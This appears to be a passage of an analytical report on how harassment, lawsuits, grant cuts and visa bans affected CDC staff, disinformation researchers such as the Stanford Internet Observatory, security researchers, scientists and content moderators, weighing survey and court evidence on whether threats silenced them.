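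Kennedy was responsible for protecting the staff and was also one of their most prominent critics, which gave them good reason to doubt that reporting a threat would help. A cabinet secretary is entitled to criticise an agency he runs, even harshly, and the gunman's reported anger about the vaccine does not establish that Kennedy's words influenced him.

Some staff still spoke out after the attack. Elizabeth Soda, a CDC employee who signed the letter, said in Axios' *Federal health workers' rage against RFK Jr. boils over* (2025) that civil servants rarely speak out but that she could no longer stay silent. The signatories were a small part of a department with tens of thousands of employees, and some had already left and so risked less. The letter followed eight months of layoffs and cancelled grants, which makes it very difficult to tell how many later resignations, if any, the shooting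 caused. It is also very difficult to tell how the shooting affected the CDC's work. In the March 2026 survey, 44 percent of state and local health workers said that information from federal health agencies had become much worse since 2024, but budget cuts, staff reductions and tighter control by political appointees could explain that decline without the shooting.

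## Disinformation researchers: legal pressure and the closing of programmes

Disinformation research is the study of how false and misleading claims spread and affect people. No law requires universities to do it, so they can drop a research group that becomes too expensive to defend. This makes it the best field in which to look for institutional withdrawal. The best-known case is the Stanford Internet Observatory, which lost most of its staff after more than a year of subpoenas and lawsuits. Since 2025 the federal government has also cancelled research grants in the field and barred foreigners who do related work.

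### What the researchers did in 2020

The Observatory opened in 2019 under Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, to study how people abuse social media. During the 2020 presidential election it worked with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and other groups in the Election Integrity Partnership.

Starbird (2023), a co-founder of the Washington centre, describes her experience of the project in *A Battle for Better Information*. State and local election officials told the researchers about rumours and helped to check them. The researchers also alerted social media companies to posts that seemed to break the companies' rules, such as posts that gave the wrong time or place to vote or made misleading claims that cast doubt on the results. The companies decided what to do about the posts. Starbird's own team mainly wrote articles and threads for the public.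 She calls the work bipartisan and says it dealt only with claims about how elections are run.

### The charge of censorship by proxy

The US First Amendment stops the government from suppressing lawful speech, but private platforms may remove whatever they choose. Critics of the project argue that officials got around this limit by passing complaints to sympathetic academics, who passed them to the platforms. If so, a university could relay a request that the government could not lawfully enforce, and the person whose post was removed might never learn where the request came from.

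In 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, described the Observatory's research as itself "the censorship of disfavored speech". NewsBusters' *ON THE RUN* (2024), from the conservative Media Research Center, describes the Observatory as a left-wing tool used to "bully Big Tech platforms into suppressing dissent". Some critics also say such work cost them money. The Right Scoop's *Judge Boasberg BLOCKS Trump visa policy* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, complains that Google marked the site as disinformation and banned it from using its advertising. It also blames lost revenue across conservative media on organisations that drew up "blacklists" of right-wing sites.

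Renée DiResta, who led research at the Observatory, rejects the central charge. She said in an interview that the government had never told the researchers to get platforms to take content down (Chopra and Pigman, 2024, *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'*).

Her denial is compatible with Starbird's account, in which officials passed information to researchers and researchers passed information to platforms. An official who reports a false rumour about polling hours has not ordered anyone to delete it. But many American election officials belong to a party, and casting doubt on an election result can be a political opinion as well as a factual error. It was therefore fair for the critics to ask who was influencing the platforms, even if their answer was wrong.

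The courts have not settled whether federal officials' contacts with social media companies violated the First Amendment. Louisiana and Missouri sued over the contacts, and a lower court restricted them until an appeals court lifted some of the limits in September 2023. On 26 June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected the case by six votes to three without deciding the First Amendment question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that neither the states nor the individuals who had joined them had standing, the right to bring a case. They had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them future harm, since platforms also had their own reasons for moderating posts. The three dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff had standing and that officials had probably violated her rights.

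### The end of the Stanford team

DiResta told Chopra and Pigman that Jordan's committee sent the Observatory a letter and then a subpoena for its emails with the executive branch and with technology platforms. She called the request very broad. The request was at least relevant, because those emails were the obvious place to look for evidence of censorship by proxy. The Observatory handed over large amounts of material, and several of its staff gave private interviews that lasted hours.

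DiResta said that people doxxed and harassed students who had worked on the project, and she accused the committee of encouraging harassment through leaked documents and selective quotation. DiResta, who was one of the investigation's targets, also said that it had found nothing to support its theory. Two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries were still under way in June 2024, according to a newspaper report quoted in *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024). *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) puts Stanford's legal costs in the millions of dollars.

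Stamos had stepped down as director in November 2023, for personal reasons according to Stanford. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, that another contract had expired and that other members of the eight-person team had been told to look for work elsewhere. The lab would stop researching elections. Jordan took credit, posting "Free speech wins again!"

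Stanford denied the report within days. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in a statement that the university had "not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". It said that its founding grants would soon run out and that the remaining staff would work under faculty leadership while it looked for new money. The College Fix's *Stanford insists Internet Observatory which engaged in election-time censorship will stay open* quotes a further promise to continue its journal, its annual conference and a group that develops teaching materials. Matt Taibbi, one of the writers to whom Elon Musk had given internal Twitter documents in 2022, had already wondered in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?* (2024) whether his side's apparent victory was real.

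Stanford said that staff would continue to study misinformation around the 2024 election, whereas Platformer reported that election research was over. According to DiResta, Stanford decided to stop "rapid response" election research, in which a team identifies and answers rumours while people are still voting. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a university can stop that work and still publish academic studies of an election afterwards. Those studies, however, come too late to correct a rumour about where to vote.

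A centre that depends on founding grants has to replace them when they end, even if nobody sues it. However, Jackson interviewed researchers and funders and found that philanthropic support for the field had held up better than expected. He concluded that cautious universities were declining to raise money for it. If Stanford did the same, its shortage of money resulted partly from the pressure. Jackson did not name the people he interviewed, and DiResta sat on the board of the outlet that published his article, although she had no part in it.

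The *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) in a later case about visas states that the Observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the inquiry, document demands and private lawsuits. The statement adds little evidence, because the judge was summarising a newspaper report as background and Stanford was not a party to the case.

Stanford gave up the Observatory's rapid election work, which critics had attacked most, and kept the journal, the conference and the teaching. A shortage of money could explain why the Observatory shrank, but pressure helps to explain why Stanford cut the election work in particular.

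### Why the Washington centre continued

The University of Washington's centre had taken part in the same project and faced lawsuits, congressional investigations and threats over it. It stayed open, but Starbird wrote that her team lost time and resources to defending itself, and that for a while it declined media requests and let its social media accounts go quiet. She also told the House committee that if she had children she would no longer be doing the work, and that her students were worried about doing it. Her account suggests that such pressure can lead researchers to censor themselves and deter others from entering the field.

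By September 2023 the centre's rapid research was running again, and it published analyses of rumours during the 2024 election. No study appears to have examined why this centre kept its election work when Stanford's did not, but the two had different structures. Starbird is a professor, and her centre had dozens of students, postdoctoral researchers, research scientists and faculty. The Observatory had a team of eight, some of them on fixed-term contracts. A university can let a contract lapse much more easily than it can stop a professor from studying her subject. Each university's legal bill may also have mattered, but the amount the University of Washington spent does not appear in these accounts.

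Other organisations responded in different ways:

- The National Institutes of Health, a federal funder of medical research, halted a planned $150 million in grants for research on health communication in 2023. Jackson reports that some people blamed political pressure.
- The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, stopped supporting the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites, although the grant was for work outside the United States.
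- Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, laid off about a dozen staff in May 2024 as a result of lawsuits by Musk and Republican state attorneys general.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, won the dismissal of a lawsuit by Musk's company X, and the publicity may have helped it. X appealed.

Jackson also found that some academics had declined to publish finished studies after their universities said they might not cover the cost of a lawsuit. Only about a dozen well-known researchers had been sued, so most of this caution came from people who had not been. Foundations had by then set up a legal defence fund, but it could not stop universities from choosing to close programmes.

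### Did universities go quiet?

Shultz (2025), in *The Global Decline of Research Communications in the Disinformation Field*, tried to measure the chilling effect across many institutions. He collected English-language posts on X from universities and academic journals between 27 June 2024 and 30 June 2025 that contained words such as "misinformation", "propaganda", "content moderation" and "polarization". He left out individual researchers to protect them. He also left out institutes that study only disinformation because, unlike general institutions, they can't drop the subject and carry on posting about other things.

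This produced 507 posts: 172 from journals, 63 from public universities in the United States, 122 from private ones and 150 from universities elsewhere. Shultz then fitted a statistical model to the daily number of posts. The model allowed for a trend before the presidential election of 5 November 2024, a sudden change on that date and a different trend afterwards.

Posting by American universities fell immediately to between 17 and 23 percent of its earlier rate, then kept declining slowly. Posting by journals and foreign universities fell less, with weaker statistical support. For comparison, Shultz repeated the analysis with medical terms, including "cancer", "diabetes" and "immune system", and found no comparable break. American universities posted almost twice as much about these subjects, on average, after the election as before it.

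He concluded that universities had become more cautious because Donald Trump's movement was hostile to disinformation research. The result is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that the election was over. Universities have much more reason to promote research on election propaganda in October than in December, whereas interest in diabetes does not depend on the election. One would also expect foreign universities to lose interest less sharply, because it was not their election. The drop came within days of the vote, more than two months before Trump took office. Universities may have been anticipating retaliation, but the timing fits the end of a campaign at least as well.

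A better comparison would use the same search terms around an earlier election, such as 2020. If posting fell just as far then, the 2024 drop could be explained without fear of the new administration. Uncontroversial election research, such as work on turnout or opinion polling, would also be a useful comparison.

The numbers are also small. If the public universities posted at a steady rate before the election and at a fifth of that rate afterwards, their 63 posts would divide into about 46 in the first four months and 17 in the following eight. A few active accounts, or one project that ended in November, could explain much of the difference.

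Some academics were leaving X at the time, but a general departure is an unlikely explanation because universities continued to post about medicine there. Politics and media departments, which may have objected to Musk more strongly than medical schools did, could still have moved to other platforms.

Shultz works for the American Sunlight Project, an organisation that analyses and counters online harms, so he is part of the field whose decline he describes. He published his method and calls the study research in progress. He counted what institutions chose to promote on one platform, which cannot establish whether researchers carried out fewer studies, since press officers might have stopped mentioning them out of caution.

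### Cancelled grants

The federal government became a direct cause of withdrawal in 2025. An executive order in January declared an end to federal "censorship" and described the previous administration's efforts against misinformation as pressure on platforms to suppress speech. In April the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, said it would no longer support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. Shultz reports that the foundation cancelled hundreds of grants for projects on misinformation and disinformation, though he does not list them or give their value.

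Cutting government funding for a whole subject can reduce oversight capacity faster than threats do. A researcher may keep working despite abuse, but a project that depends on a federal grant usually cannot last long without it. Governments can choose what research to fund, and such cuts are not targeted harassment as this report uses the term, because they are not aimed at identifiable people.

### Visa bans

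The visa policy targeted individuals. On 28 May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring speech that American law protects, which could also apply to their close relatives. Most of the examples in an internal memorandum involved government power, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or fining the platforms. The State Department first used the policy in July, against a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, several of his colleagues and members of their families.

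In December the department widened the policy. It instructed consular officers to examine the work histories, online profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If officers found work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, trust and safety, or combating misinformation, they were to look for grounds to refuse the visa. The government has acknowledged the guidance but never released it, so its wording comes from press reports.

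On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. Rubio called this an attack on American platforms and the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had warned Musk in a 2024 letter that X could face penalties under European law.
- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents hate and disinformation and urges advertisers and platforms to act.
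- Clare Melford runs the Global Disinformation Index.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German charity that helps people who face online abuse to have it removed and to take legal action.

Ahmed was already living in the United States as a lawful permanent resident. Rubio had found him deportable four days earlier without warning him. A court temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. *Trump visa policy chills free speech* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that a State Department official called the five names "illustrative not exhaustive".

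### The court's findings on fear

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Ahmed and Melford both lead member organisations. Each side accused the other of censorship. The Coalition's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) called the administration's actions a "brazen and far-reaching campaign" of censorship. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues.

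To sue, the coalition had to show that the policy had harmed its own work. Its executive director, Brandi Geurkink, testified in writing that noncitizen members had refused to put their names to its report on the state of the field, and that nobody would speak publicly about the policy. Several members asked the coalition to remove their names from its website. At meetings, many stopped signing in or keeping a shared record of their work. The coalition suspended its American events and split its annual summit in two so that members would not have to cross a border, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. It also shelved workshops on data access.

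One member, whom the court calls Member A, said they had stopped travelling abroad for fear of being unable to return and had limited their advocacy to work behind the scenes. Another, Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said she censored her writing and public speaking and weighed the risk of detention before accepting even domestic invitations.

The government replied that these people had made their own choices and that their fears were subjective. The Supreme Court has held that people cannot create a right to sue by reacting to a harm they merely imagine. Boasberg accepted that this argument had some force, but found that the members were responding predictably to a real threat. The State Department had already acted against the heads of two member organisations, had said it was ready to add names, and had warned others in the field to "reverse course". The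 plaintiffs in *Murthy* had failed to connect the government's conduct to future decisions by platforms, whereas in this case the government had publicly told people what it wanted them to do.

The evidence of chilled speech comes from one side, and no one counted how many of the 500 members had changed their behaviour. It is still more specific than Shultz's data, because the witnesses named the activities they gave up and explained why. The government mainly disputed whether their withdrawal amounted to a legal injury. Some of the fear came before the bans, as foreign members living in the United States had already stayed away from the coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin, which almost certainly took place before Rubio's announcement on 23 December. Other immigration measures may have contributed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology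 Researchers* notes that the administration was also trying to deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian advocacy.

The government argued that the policy protected Americans from foreign censorship. Its lawyer said at the May hearing that the five people had worked for or with foreign governments and that the policy concerned their actions, not their words. He added that someone who merely argued for content moderation, with no ties to a foreign government, had nothing to fear. The government also argued that courts should defer to the executive on immigration and foreign affairs.

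Boasberg agreed that the government could act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America, and thought Breton's case was closer than the others. When he asked how the private researchers and charity leaders fitted that description, the government's lawyer said he didn't have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five people. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by penalising one side of a debate, since a foreigner who argued for less moderation would have had no similar reason to worry.

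Opponents of the ruling consider it biased. The title of a post on the legal blog Internet Cases, *Anti-Trump judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship*, stresses the government's stated purpose for the policy. Protecting Americans from foreign censorship is a legitimate purpose, but the December guidance covered anyone with relevant work experience, including a compliance officer who had never dealt with a government.

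Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists no appeal among the filings up to 4 November 2026. On that date the court granted the rest of the coalition's request to clarify what the suspension covers.

The ruling does not affect individual decisions, so it did not by itself lift the bans on the five Europeans. Boasberg also declined, for the time being, to bar the government from using information disclosed in the case to enforce immigration law, because the suspension had reduced that risk and he saw no concrete threat of other retaliation. A foreign researcher deciding whether to publish under her own name therefore has some legal protection, but it is temporary, and she could lose the right to live in the country if the legal challenge later fails.

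## Security researchers and scientists: do threats silence people?

In surveys and interviews, security researchers and scientists have described what they did after a threat or an attack. Their answers are better evidence of whether individuals went quiet than the fall in university posts about disinformation, which could not show this. Most left their published work in place, and many scientists kept speaking in public. Avoiding a topic or hiding one's name seems more common than retracting a finding. The evidence includes very few people who left their field altogether.

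Security researchers look for flaws in software, trace leaked data and investigate the criminals who exploit both. Those who probe a company's product uninvited are in much the same position as independent red-teamers of AI models. Their findings can embarrass the company, and they often can't be sure the law protects them.

### What people did after a threat

The journalists Zack Whittaker and "Dissent Doe", a pseudonym, ran the pilot survey behind *Under Pressure* between 20 December 2025 and 18 January 2026. They advertised it on their websites and social media as a survey about threats, and 112 people replied, 90 of them security researchers and 22 journalists. People with a threat to report had more reason to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how common threats are, but it is more useful for learning how people respond to them.

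The report gives two totals for legal threats, 69 percent of respondents in one place and about half in another. Both figures probably describe the same 59 people, who make up 69 percent of the 86 respondents who reported any threat and 53 percent of all 112 respondents. The separate figures for researchers (52 percent) and journalists (55 percent) also work out to 59 people in total.

Among those who had faced a legal threat, 79 percent had received an informal one, such as an email or a phone call, and 69 percent a formal demand or letter, but only 8 percent reported a lawsuit. Sixty-three percent did not retract or change their work after a legal threat, compared with 85 percent of researchers threatened by criminals. The 85 percent figure covers only about 28 people and leaves out journalists, who seemed more likely than researchers to back down when criminals threatened them. The gap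 is therefore uncertain, but it fits the account of one researcher who had retracted after a legal threat and refused to after a criminal one.

Of the 25 respondents who had received threats from criminals of violence against themselves or their families, only six considered the threat credible, and the FBI had warned four of those six about it. Three people had experienced swatting. A company's threat to sue is easier to believe because the company can usually afford to do it.

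Legal threats also put pressure on employers. Some respondents said their employer decided to retract because it did not want to fight or risk a lawsuit. Others had no employer or lawyer to defend them. One researcher delayed publication after a legal threat and wrote, "My company didn't want to deal with legal intimidation". Even a delay can do harm, because people keep using the flawed product in the meantime. As at Stanford, the institution's willingness to pay for a defence could matter more than the researcher's courage.

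Almost three quarters of respondents who had faced a legal threat consulted a lawyer. Doe and Whittaker asked people to rate their greatest concern about a legal threat from 1 to 10. Those who chose 5 or below tended to stand by their work, while those who chose 6 or above were divided. Some respondents did not seem confident that they understood their legal risk, and may have retracted to be safe. Clearer law could prevent some of these retractions, which is one argument for legal safe harbours for people who test systems in good faith.

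A retraction can be appropriate if the researcher made a mistake or published data that should have stayed private. Doe and Whittaker asked people who had retracted whether the threat was justified, but did not publish a count of the answers.

### Work that nobody starts

Forty-nine respondents (44 percent), including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. One journalist who had never been threatened by a criminal had still avoided writing about certain entities for fear of retaliation. A researcher described an employer that temporarily banned any public comment on a particular gang because staff or their families might become targets. Other respondents had dropped a story or a line of research.

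The question covered any effect that fear had "ever" had, so someone who abandoned a year's investigation and someone who published under an employer's name would both have answered yes. Publishing anonymously may even protect the work, but it makes a finding harder for outsiders to assess, and the researcher gets no credit. One malware researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena no longer puts a name on anything.

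A count of retractions leaves out work that people decided not to begin. Suppose twenty researchers each suspect a different flaw in the products of a company known for suing its critics. Eight decide not to investigate. The other twelve publish, six of them receive a legal letter, and two of those six retract. A survey of the six recipients would find that 67 percent stood by their work, slightly more than in *Under Pressure*. But the public would learn about only ten of the twenty flaws. If the company became more aggressive, the most nervous of the twelve might also decide not to investigate, and the share of recipients who stood by their work could rise because only the boldest were left.

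### Scientists who carried on

The German survey of researchers mentioned earlier provides some of the best evidence that scientists persist. Blümel and Brandt (2026), in *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany*, drew their sample from addresses on the websites of 158 universities and research institutions. Of the 51,470 people whose addresses worked, 2,621 (about 5 percent) gave valid answers. Although the researchers chose whom to invite at random, the low response rate leaves the same doubt as in the surveys of election officials.

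Sokolovska (2025) reports the main survey results in *Tackling hostility towards scientists*, a collection of guidance for researchers and universities. Forty-five percent of respondents had experienced some form of hostility, most often condescension, doubts about their competence or trolling. Seventy-nine percent disagreed that hostile acts had made them doubt their public statements. According to Henschel, Blümel told the Berlin workshop that many scientists had responded by engaging more. The milder published claim is that most researchers maintain their engagement.

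A climate scientist can be certain of her results and still be unwilling to repeat them in an interview. In the same survey, 72 percent agreed that attacks may lead researchers to avoid controversial topics. This was an opinion about researchers in general, so it doesn't show how many respondents had avoided a topic themselves.

Blümel and Brandt also found that scientists who communicate more with the public run a higher risk of threats. A comparison at one point in time could therefore find more public engagement among scientists who had faced attacks, even if the attacks had made all of them more cautious. There were also large differences between fields, which the averages don't show. Ten percent of sociologists reported attacks serious enough to have legal consequences, such as threats of violence, compared with 2 percent in the reference group, so most respondents had much less reason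 to withdraw.

Ashley Anderson of Colorado State University told the same workshop that conflict does not deter scientists from communicating online. She had tested this in research on what motivates scientists to correct misinformation. Her finding counts against the assumption that any unpleasantness drives experts away, but it has less bearing on threats, because an argument is much milder than a threat and people who correct misinformation probably expect some argument.

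The journal *Science* asked 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19 about harassment, and 510 replied. According to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic*, 38 percent had experienced at least one type of attack. *Flight or flight?* (Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler, 2025) notes in its review of earlier research that those who had were more likely to block people on social media or stop reading comments than to refuse publicity. This is encouraging, because the public loses nothing when a scientist blocks an abusive stranger. Only 7 percent of those who had experienced harassment received legal support from their employer, and 5 percent received help with security.

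### Scientists who changed course

Other surveys found more withdrawal. Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, reports that about 40 percent of Australian scientists and 60 percent of those elsewhere who answered a 2021 survey said that trolling and personal attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media. Like the question about fear in *Under Pressure*, this question covers anything from mild reluctance to complete silence.

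*Digital vulnerabilities and online harassment of academics* (Eslen-Ziya, Giorgi and Ahi, 2023) reports that, of 81 academics who had experienced online harassment, 72 percent had blocked people, 32 percent had limited their public appearances and 20 percent were thinking about changing the subject of their work. The researchers recruited participants mainly through their own networks and describe the sample as unrepresentative. Only about 16 people were thinking about changing their subject, and they may not have gone on to change it.

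For *The dark side of public visibility*, Chen, Blanchett and Lecourt (2025) surveyed 732 academics who had written for The Conversation Canada, a news site where scholars explain their research. Just over a quarter had received toxic comments, according to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian science communication group. Chen and colleagues found that the comments led some of them to avoid certain topics or keep their views to themselves, and to reconsider sharing their research with the public at all. These academics had all chosen to write for a general audience, so even people who wanted to speak publicly could become more cautious.

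*I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of what people changed after harassment. It draws on interviews with 17 academics, journalists and activists who had been harassed online. One interviewee had worked on a study of 4chan, an anonymous message board, whose users attacked the researchers. Afterward, the interviewee stepped back from sensitive projects with that team, even though the 4chan paper was among the interviewee's most cited. A professor who had ideas for research on how people treat women online chose other subjects because she expected an uproar.

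Some participants continued their research but changed how they worked. One computer scientist did a project without the usual research team to keep students out of danger. Another brought students into a later paper but stayed first author to draw attention away from them. Some had waited for tenure, which makes a professor very hard to dismiss, before starting contentious work. Two had changed institutions because theirs did not give them the support they needed to continue. These changes allowed some of the research to continue, but a professor working alone can do less than a team, and a study postponed until tenure may be finished years late.

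Doerfler and colleagues also distinguish harassers by motive. Criminals and extremists under study often want the research to stop, and they may escalate if the first threat fails. People who join an online pile-on are more likely to want approval from others, and may know little about the work. Participants who faced harassers who wanted the research to stop reported serious physical and financial risks but often less emotional harm, while hateful abuse about someone's sex or race was harder to bear. Security researchers can reasonably expect threats from people who want their work to stop, because criminals and companies stand to lose from their findings.

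Marcinkowski and colleagues use a model from health psychology to suggest why some people withdraw and others persist. In this model, people who feel seriously threatened take a protective step if it seems effective and easy, but if nothing seems likely to work, they try to suppress the fear and carry on as before. Scientists can protect themselves quite easily by declining interviews, although a sense of duty or the demands of a career may deter them. Among 4,207 scientists in Germany, willingness to engage with the public varied with how severe the threat seemed and how suitable withdrawal seemed as a response. The sample included scientists who had never commented publicly on COVID-19 and had only seen what happened to others.

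On this account, the consequences of withdrawing matter as much as the severity of the threat. An independent red-teamer can abandon a target without telling anyone, but an evaluator who has agreed to deliver a report would have to explain its absence, and may therefore be more likely to soften the report than to drop it.

### People the surveys could not reach

All of these studies sampled people who were still working in the field, or who had got far enough to publish in it:

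- The German survey used addresses from university websites, so anyone who had left academia was unlikely to receive an invitation.
- *Science* contacted people who had published on COVID-19, which excluded anyone who had abandoned the subject before publishing.
- *Under Pressure* asked respondents to describe themselves as security researchers or journalists, with no option for someone who used to be one. Some 94 percent of the researchers had at least three years' experience, so the survey says little about newcomers.

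As with election officials, leaving out those who quit can make a group look more resilient than it was. If 100 researchers receive threats, 20 leave the field and 60 of the remaining 80 carry on unchanged, a survey of those who remain will show that 75 percent carried on, although only 60 percent of the original 100 did. This bias may be offset if people with the worst experiences are more likely to reply, but the published results don't show by how much.

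Doerfler and colleagues looked for people whom harassment had silenced or driven out, but found few. Only one of their participants, an undergraduate, was still a student. Professors may have kept students away from dangerous projects, but some students may also have been harassed and told nobody, or left. One professor had seen "excellent first rank students" abandon their doctorates because they did not feel up to the battle. Two other participants had been harassed, one as a doctoral student and the other as a postdoctoral researcher. Both later became faculty members, so a survey would have counted them as having stayed, but they now deliberately avoid the kind of work that provoked the harassment.

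Publicly visible scientists are an even more selective group. For *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) interviewed 15 university communications staff in nine countries. The staff described scientists censoring themselves after attacks, although some of the scientists later returned to public work. Those who remain most visible tend to be willing to put up with hostility, so their persistence is a poor guide to how their colleagues would react.

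A better study would choose its participants before they received any threats and follow them for several years, even if they changed jobs. Researchers could then use publication records to see who had switched topics, and interviews to find out why. Little research of this kind exists. A 2024 review from Wissenschaft im Dialog, a German science communication organisation, found that most studies of attacks on scientists describe individual cases, analyse a single online debate or survey an unrepresentative group once.

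## Content moderators: named managers and hidden workers

Most of the scientists in those surveys had worked under their own names. In content moderation, a few managers are public figures, while many workers remove posts anonymously, often for a contractor in another country. Comparing these managers and workers helps show whether anonymity protects people and whose fear changes a company's decisions.

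People often confuse the illness moderators can develop from viewing violent material all day with the harm they can suffer when someone targets them over a decision. Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor, and then developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he blames the graphic content, and in 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta. Counselling and shorter shifts might have helped him, but they wouldn't protect a moderator whose address is known to an armed group.

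Sama dismissed Motaung soon after he tried to form a trade union. He calls this union busting, whereas Sama says he had bullied and coerced colleagues. The court postponed a ruling in February 2026. If Motaung's account is right, Sama punished him for organising workers, not for removing a post.

### Yoel Roth at Twitter

In May 2020 Yoel Roth's team at Twitter put a fact-checking label on one of Donald Trump's posts for the first time. The post claimed that postal voting was prone to fraud and that the coming election would be rigged. Roth describes what followed in his Portside essay, *Trump Attacked Me. Then Musk Did. It Wasn't an Accident*. The next morning a White House adviser publicly named him. The New York Post then put his old jokes about Trump and other Republicans on its cover, and Trump called him a "hater". For months, strangers demanded that he be sacked, jailed or killed.

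The attacks resumed in December 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and Roth resigned. Musk gave internal documents to selected writers, who published them as the "Twitter Files" and often named Roth. Musk also took a paragraph of Roth's doctoral dissertation out of context to claim that Roth condoned paedophilia. Roth then received thousands of threatening messages, and he and his husband sold their home and moved. The early Twitter Files also named junior staff, including an employee in the Philippines who was doxxed and severely harassed.

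Some of the scrutiny was fair. Roth applied Twitter's rules to Trump's posts, so it was reasonable to question him about the jokes he had made about Trump. Congress also had good reason to examine why Twitter blocked a New York Post story in October 2020 about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of Trump's opponent. Bove (2023), in *Twitter's ex-safety chief says he got a 'wave of homophobic and antisemitic*, reports that former Twitter executives admitted to Congress that this was a mistake. But many people contribute to a decision like this, and the public tends to blame the one whose name it knows. Roth had argued against the block. Roth (2023), in *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, told the House committee that he had recommended only that Twitter's algorithms stop promoting the articles.

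Neither Trump nor Musk is known to have offered to stop attacking Roth in return for a particular decision. Roth believes the 2020 attacks were meant to make Twitter reluctant to moderate Trump again, and he says they worked. During the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, overruled the trust and safety team's recommendation to ban Trump and suspended him for 12 hours instead. Twitter banned him two days later. According to Roth, the company encouraged staff to look for solutions that avoided angry press coverage, congressional hearings and harassment of employees. As a result, he says, it let Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene break its rules at least five times before banning one of her accounts.

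Other former employees support part of this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the Jan. 6 probe found out about social media* (2023) describes an unpublished memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the riot. The staff found that platforms, especially Twitter, had bent their rules to avoid penalising conservatives "out of fear of reprisals". One former employee testified that Twitter was "terrified of the backlash" it would face if it applied its rules to Trump.

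A backlash can mean lost users, hostile laws or angry politicians as well as threats to staff. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, three of the committee's investigators conclude that platforms resisted stronger action mainly for political reasons and had for years written rules to protect Trump and his supporters. Roth says Twitter debated for years before it labelled a post by Trump. Twitter was reluctant to act long before strangers began threatening Roth, so the harassment may have prolonged its caution but did not cause it.

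One dispute inside Twitter shows how hard it is to tell whether a judgement has been softened. Before the riot, staff drafted a rule against coded calls for violence, such as "locked and loaded". Del Harvey, Roth's predecessor as head of trust and safety, blocked it, saying people might use the phrase when talking about self-defence. The phrase appeared in only a small fraction of the hundreds of posts behind the proposal, so her staff concluded that she wanted to avoid a controversial crackdown on right-wing users. They may have been right, but her stated reason was reasonable, and she did not testify.

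Reason's *A Former Twitter Executive's Highly Selective Concern About 'Coercive Influences'* objects that Roth treats Republican criticism of moderation as coercion but sees no problem when powerful Democrats press platforms to remove posts. The objection is fair about political pressure, since a company can loosen or tighten its moderation to please either party. It doesn't apply to the death threats, which are harassment regardless of the senders' politics.

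### Workers whom the public never sees

Anonymous moderators are much harder to threaten, but they can lose their anonymity suddenly. In late 2016, a Facebook software bug showed moderators' personal profiles to the administrators of groups they had policed. Fortune (2017) reports that the bug affected more than 1,000 workers in 22 departments and lasted a month. About 40 of them worked on terrorist content in Dublin, according to Quartz, and Facebook classed six as high priority because possible terrorists had seen their information.

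One of the six, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, found that seven people linked to a suspected terrorist group had viewed his profile. ITPro's *Facebook mistakenly reveals moderators to 'terrorists'* reports that he quit his job, fled Ireland and spent months in hiding in eastern Europe. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had no evidence of threats against any of the workers and had not found that suspected Islamic State members had viewed their profiles. Even if Facebook was right, the exposure was enough to make him quit and flee. Nobody had demanded anything of him, and there is no sign that Facebook changed what it removed.

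Members of the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, told Sama's moderators in Kenya to stop removing the group's posts or "face dire consequences", according to court documents reported by Claims Journal (2024). One moderator received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses. He said he had since been afraid even to visit his family in Ethiopia. The moderators say that Sama first accused them of inventing the messages, then agreed to investigate and moved one of them to a safehouse. Sama said it could not comment on the allegations, and neither Meta nor the rebels answered requests for comment.

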